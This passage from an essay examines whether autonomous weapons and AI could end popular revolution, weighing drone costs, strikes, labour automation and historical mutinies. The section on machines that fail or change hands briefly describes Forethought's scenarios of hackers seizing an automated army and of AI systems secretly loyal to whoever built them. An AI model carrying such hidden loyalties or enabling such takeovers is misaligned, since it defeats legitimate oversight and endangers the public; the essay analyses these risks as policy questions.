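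Still, Amodei told CBS News that officers had said losing Anthropic's models would set them back six to twelve months or more. A supplier's refusal can therefore delay a government, although a rival may be ready to take the supplier's place. Amodei's objection was also narrower than a soldier's refusal to fire on a crowd, since he said he was not categorically against fully autonomous weapons.

The United States has several AI companies to choose from, but most governments have none that could build such a system. Kingston warns that foreign sellers could withhold upgrades or use a hidden "kill switch" to disable weapons remotely. A small dictatorship with an imported drone army would depend on its supplier much as Batista depended on American arms in 1958. If the supplier is another dictatorship, its help may be more reliable.

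### Machines that decline, fail or change hands

Engineers could build weapons that reject some orders. Forethought recommends that military AI follow the law, that several suppliers develop it, and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. Orders might need the approval of several senior officials, and judges might be able to veto them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay from 2026, Amodei suggests giving a court or a legal review panel an off switch and training the systems to respond to legitimate oversight. He would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.

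These rules could work in a democracy that adopts them before anyone tries to seize power. A dictator who buys weapons to protect himself has no reason to choose ones that can refuse orders. Even in a democracy, the head of government may persuade the army to put his orders first, especially during a war. Forethought adds that nobody has worked out what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when each side claims legal authority.

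Rules against coups also give a revolution less protection than they may seem to. A popular revolution breaks the government's rules by definition. The crowd in Jaleh Square had gathered illegally, and the soldiers who helped overthrow the shah were mutineers. A weapon that always followed the law would refuse to help a general arrest parliament, but it might obey a lawful order to clear a square. Soldiers, by contrast, have often refused probably legal orders because they did not want to kill the people in front of them.

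Limits on force would protect a crowd better than limits on who may give orders. Under the UN standards that Human Rights Watch sets out, police may use firearms only when lives are at risk. A machine that followed this rule would not shoot peaceful marchers, even if their march was illegal. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could apply the rule, because it would have to read faces and voices and tell a frightened person from a threatening one. Future software may prove this doubt wrong, but a ruler who wants a massacre could simply leave the rule out.

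Automated weapons may fail even without refusing orders. Bad weather and jamming stop many drones, and Amodei told CBS News that AI models have a basic unpredictability that nobody has solved. In a capital, where the ruler's supporters live next to his opponents, a few mistakes could do him serious harm. Identical machines are also likely to make the same mistakes. Soldiers usually waver one company at a time, so a commander can isolate the doubtful ones, but a software fault could stop a whole fleet at once.

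An attacker could exploit shared faults too. Forethought describes how someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could disable part of an automated army and take over the rest. It also considers AI systems secretly loyal to the person who had them built. A ruler with automated weapons would have less to fear from soldiers but more from programmers. The public would gain little from this, because generals, company executives or foreign governments would be best able to take over the machines.

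The crowd might also lose its traditional source of weapons. In Petrograd in 1917 and Budapest in 1956, anyone who got hold of an army rifle could fire it. A government could lock its drones so that they accept only commands with the right cryptographic key. Rebels who broke into a depot could not use the drones there unless they had a defector with the key or enough time to replace the electronics.

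### Cheap drones and who can buy them

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, has helped to popularise a comparison that suggests the opposite. In July 2015 he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell announced an open letter against autonomous weapons, which more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had already signed (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). The letter, published in The Conversation, predicted that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because, unlike nuclear bombs, they need no rare materials, so armies could mass-produce them and they would reach the black market.

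Orwell's rule implies that a weapon that cheap should improve the people's chances. But the letter's signatories expected dictators as well as terrorists and warlords to get the weapons, which they thought ideal for "subduing populations".

Prices so far support the comparison. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, describes a soldier with a $500 drone and $300 goggles destroying a $5 million tank. At $500 each, 1,000 drones cost $500,000, which a rebel group with donors abroad can raise. DroneXL also reports that the Mexican cartel CJNG uses drones and AI tools. Rebels in Myanmar and Syria have used cheap drones effectively against isolated outposts, although human pilots controlled nearly all of them.

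Governments benefit from low prices too. At $500 each, Amodei's 10 million drones would cost $5 billion, which is well under 1 percent of annual American military spending but more than half of Iran's estimated military spending in 2024. The $5 billion doesn't include the depots, spare batteries or AI.

Following every citizen would cost more. If a small drone can fly for half an hour and needs an hour to recharge, keeping one person in sight at all times would take three drones. A city of nine million people would need 27 million, at a cost of $13.5 billion, and the drones would lose sight of anyone who went indoors. Phones and cameras already track people far more cheaply, and Amodei expects AI to read communications in bulk and list everyone who disagrees with the government. A ruler with such a list might need only a few thousand drones to kill or threaten the people who organise strikes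 and marches before crowds formed.

How widely the weapons spread probably depends on which part of them is scarce. A program that recognises a truck can run on a cheap chip and be copied for free, so rebels should get that kind of autonomy quickly. Coordinating thousands of drones while an enemy tries to jam them is harder and may require a lot of data and computing power. Amodei thinks that only someone with comparably powerful AI could defend against powerful AI, and that populations would not have it. He regards chips as the main bottleneck. People can download capable AI models, which weakens his point, but a government will usually have many more chips to run them on.

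So Walsh and Amodei may both be right, because they have different weapons in mind. The comparison with the Kalashnikov is also limited, because a Kalashnikov still works after thirty years in a barn, while drones in Ukraine have gone out of date within months as the enemy learned to jam them. Rebels who rely on drones need a continuing supply of parts, mostly from Chinese factories, and a neighbouring government can cut it off.

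Cheap autonomous drones would help guerrillas with territory and a friendly border more than they would help a crowd in a capital. If supporters of an unarmed crowd attacked with drones, they would give soldiers a reason to shoot. If machines replaced the soldiers, such attacks would not risk frightening troops into shooting, but the crowd would also have no troops it could persuade to hold their fire.

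### Making people work and pay taxes

A government that can kill any opponent still needs money, food and electricity. Quigley's point about the rifle applies to the armed drone, which can be used to threaten or kill a train driver but not to drive the train. The threat may be enough to make the driver work. Slave owners used armed guards to extract labour for centuries, and the commandants of Soviet camps did so for decades, mainly in work such as picking cotton or felling trees, where a guard could easily see how much each person had done. Automated guards might make such systems cheaper, but they would be less useful for getting good work out of a surgeon or a software engineer, whose bad work can go unnoticed for months.

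Smith answers that rulers may not need the public's work. He compares a rich class served by robots to the government of an oil state, which lives on its exports and needs taxpayers less. Forethought makes the same comparison for a government that taxes AI companies instead of citizens. Iran, one of Smith's examples of a country that lives on resources, shows a weakness in the comparison. The shah had oil money until his oil workers went on strike. A ruler whose income comes from a few sources doesn't depend on most of his subjects, but he still depends on the people who work at those sources.

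The strongest form of the claim requires both robot soldiers and robot workers. Forethought argues that a new ruler could defeat strikes by replacing the strikers with AI. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Kingston points to China's "dark factories", which are automated enough to run with the lights off, and warns that people could lose the power to stop weapons from being made as well as from being fired. But robots that could replace a whole workforce do not exist yet, and dark factories still depend on people for repairs, power and raw materials.

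A ruler could also settle for an economy that produces only enough to feed his supporters and keep the machines running. North Korea's government has survived famine and extreme poverty with human guards. Automated force could arrive well before automated labour, and a government with only automated force might survive strikes that half paralysed the country.

### Why earlier failures are weak evidence

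The failure of earlier claims that new weapons had made popular revolution impossible is weak evidence against the same claim about autonomous weapons. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that autonomous weapons will end popular revolution. The earlier failures should lower that figure only if they were more likely in a world where the new claim is false than in one where it is true. Magazine rifles and tanks needed willing crews in both worlds. Soldiers would have deserted the tsar in 1917 whether or not autonomous weapons could stop a revolution a century later, so his fall is hardly evidence about those weapons.

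Predictions of a change can fail repeatedly before one comes true, as happened with predictions that machines would replace horses. In the nineteenth century some people expected railways to make horses unnecessary, but the number of horses in the United States kept growing because they were still needed to carry goods to and from stations. The failure of that prediction was little guide to the effect of motor vehicles, which could do this work too. The number of horses and mules in the country fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

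Earlier predictions failed for reasons besides the need for willing crews, so their failure is still some evidence against the claim that automated weapons are different. Orwell's forecast for the colonies failed largely because empires ran short of money and could not govern people who would not cooperate. Autonomous weapons would not remove either problem unless they also became cheap and robots could replace uncooperative workers.

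One early forecast also concerned soldiers' refusal to follow orders: Jane predicted that refusal would be rarer among aircrews. The Libyan pilots who flew to Malta counted against this forecast, but most Syrian pilots bore it out. This mixed result is the closest thing to a precedent for autonomous weapons, but these are supposed to make refusal by the weapon itself impossible, not just rarer, although the people who maintain it could still refuse.

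The record is a better guide to dates, since Thring's 1968 forecast was premature. Smith's couple of decades end around 2034, and the five to ten years that Forethought mentions end between 2030 and 2035. These dates are more plausible than Thring's was, because AI has improved much faster since 2014 than most people expected. But an army also has to buy the machines, learn to trust them and get rid of its soldiers, and generals have usually been slow to give up soldiers.
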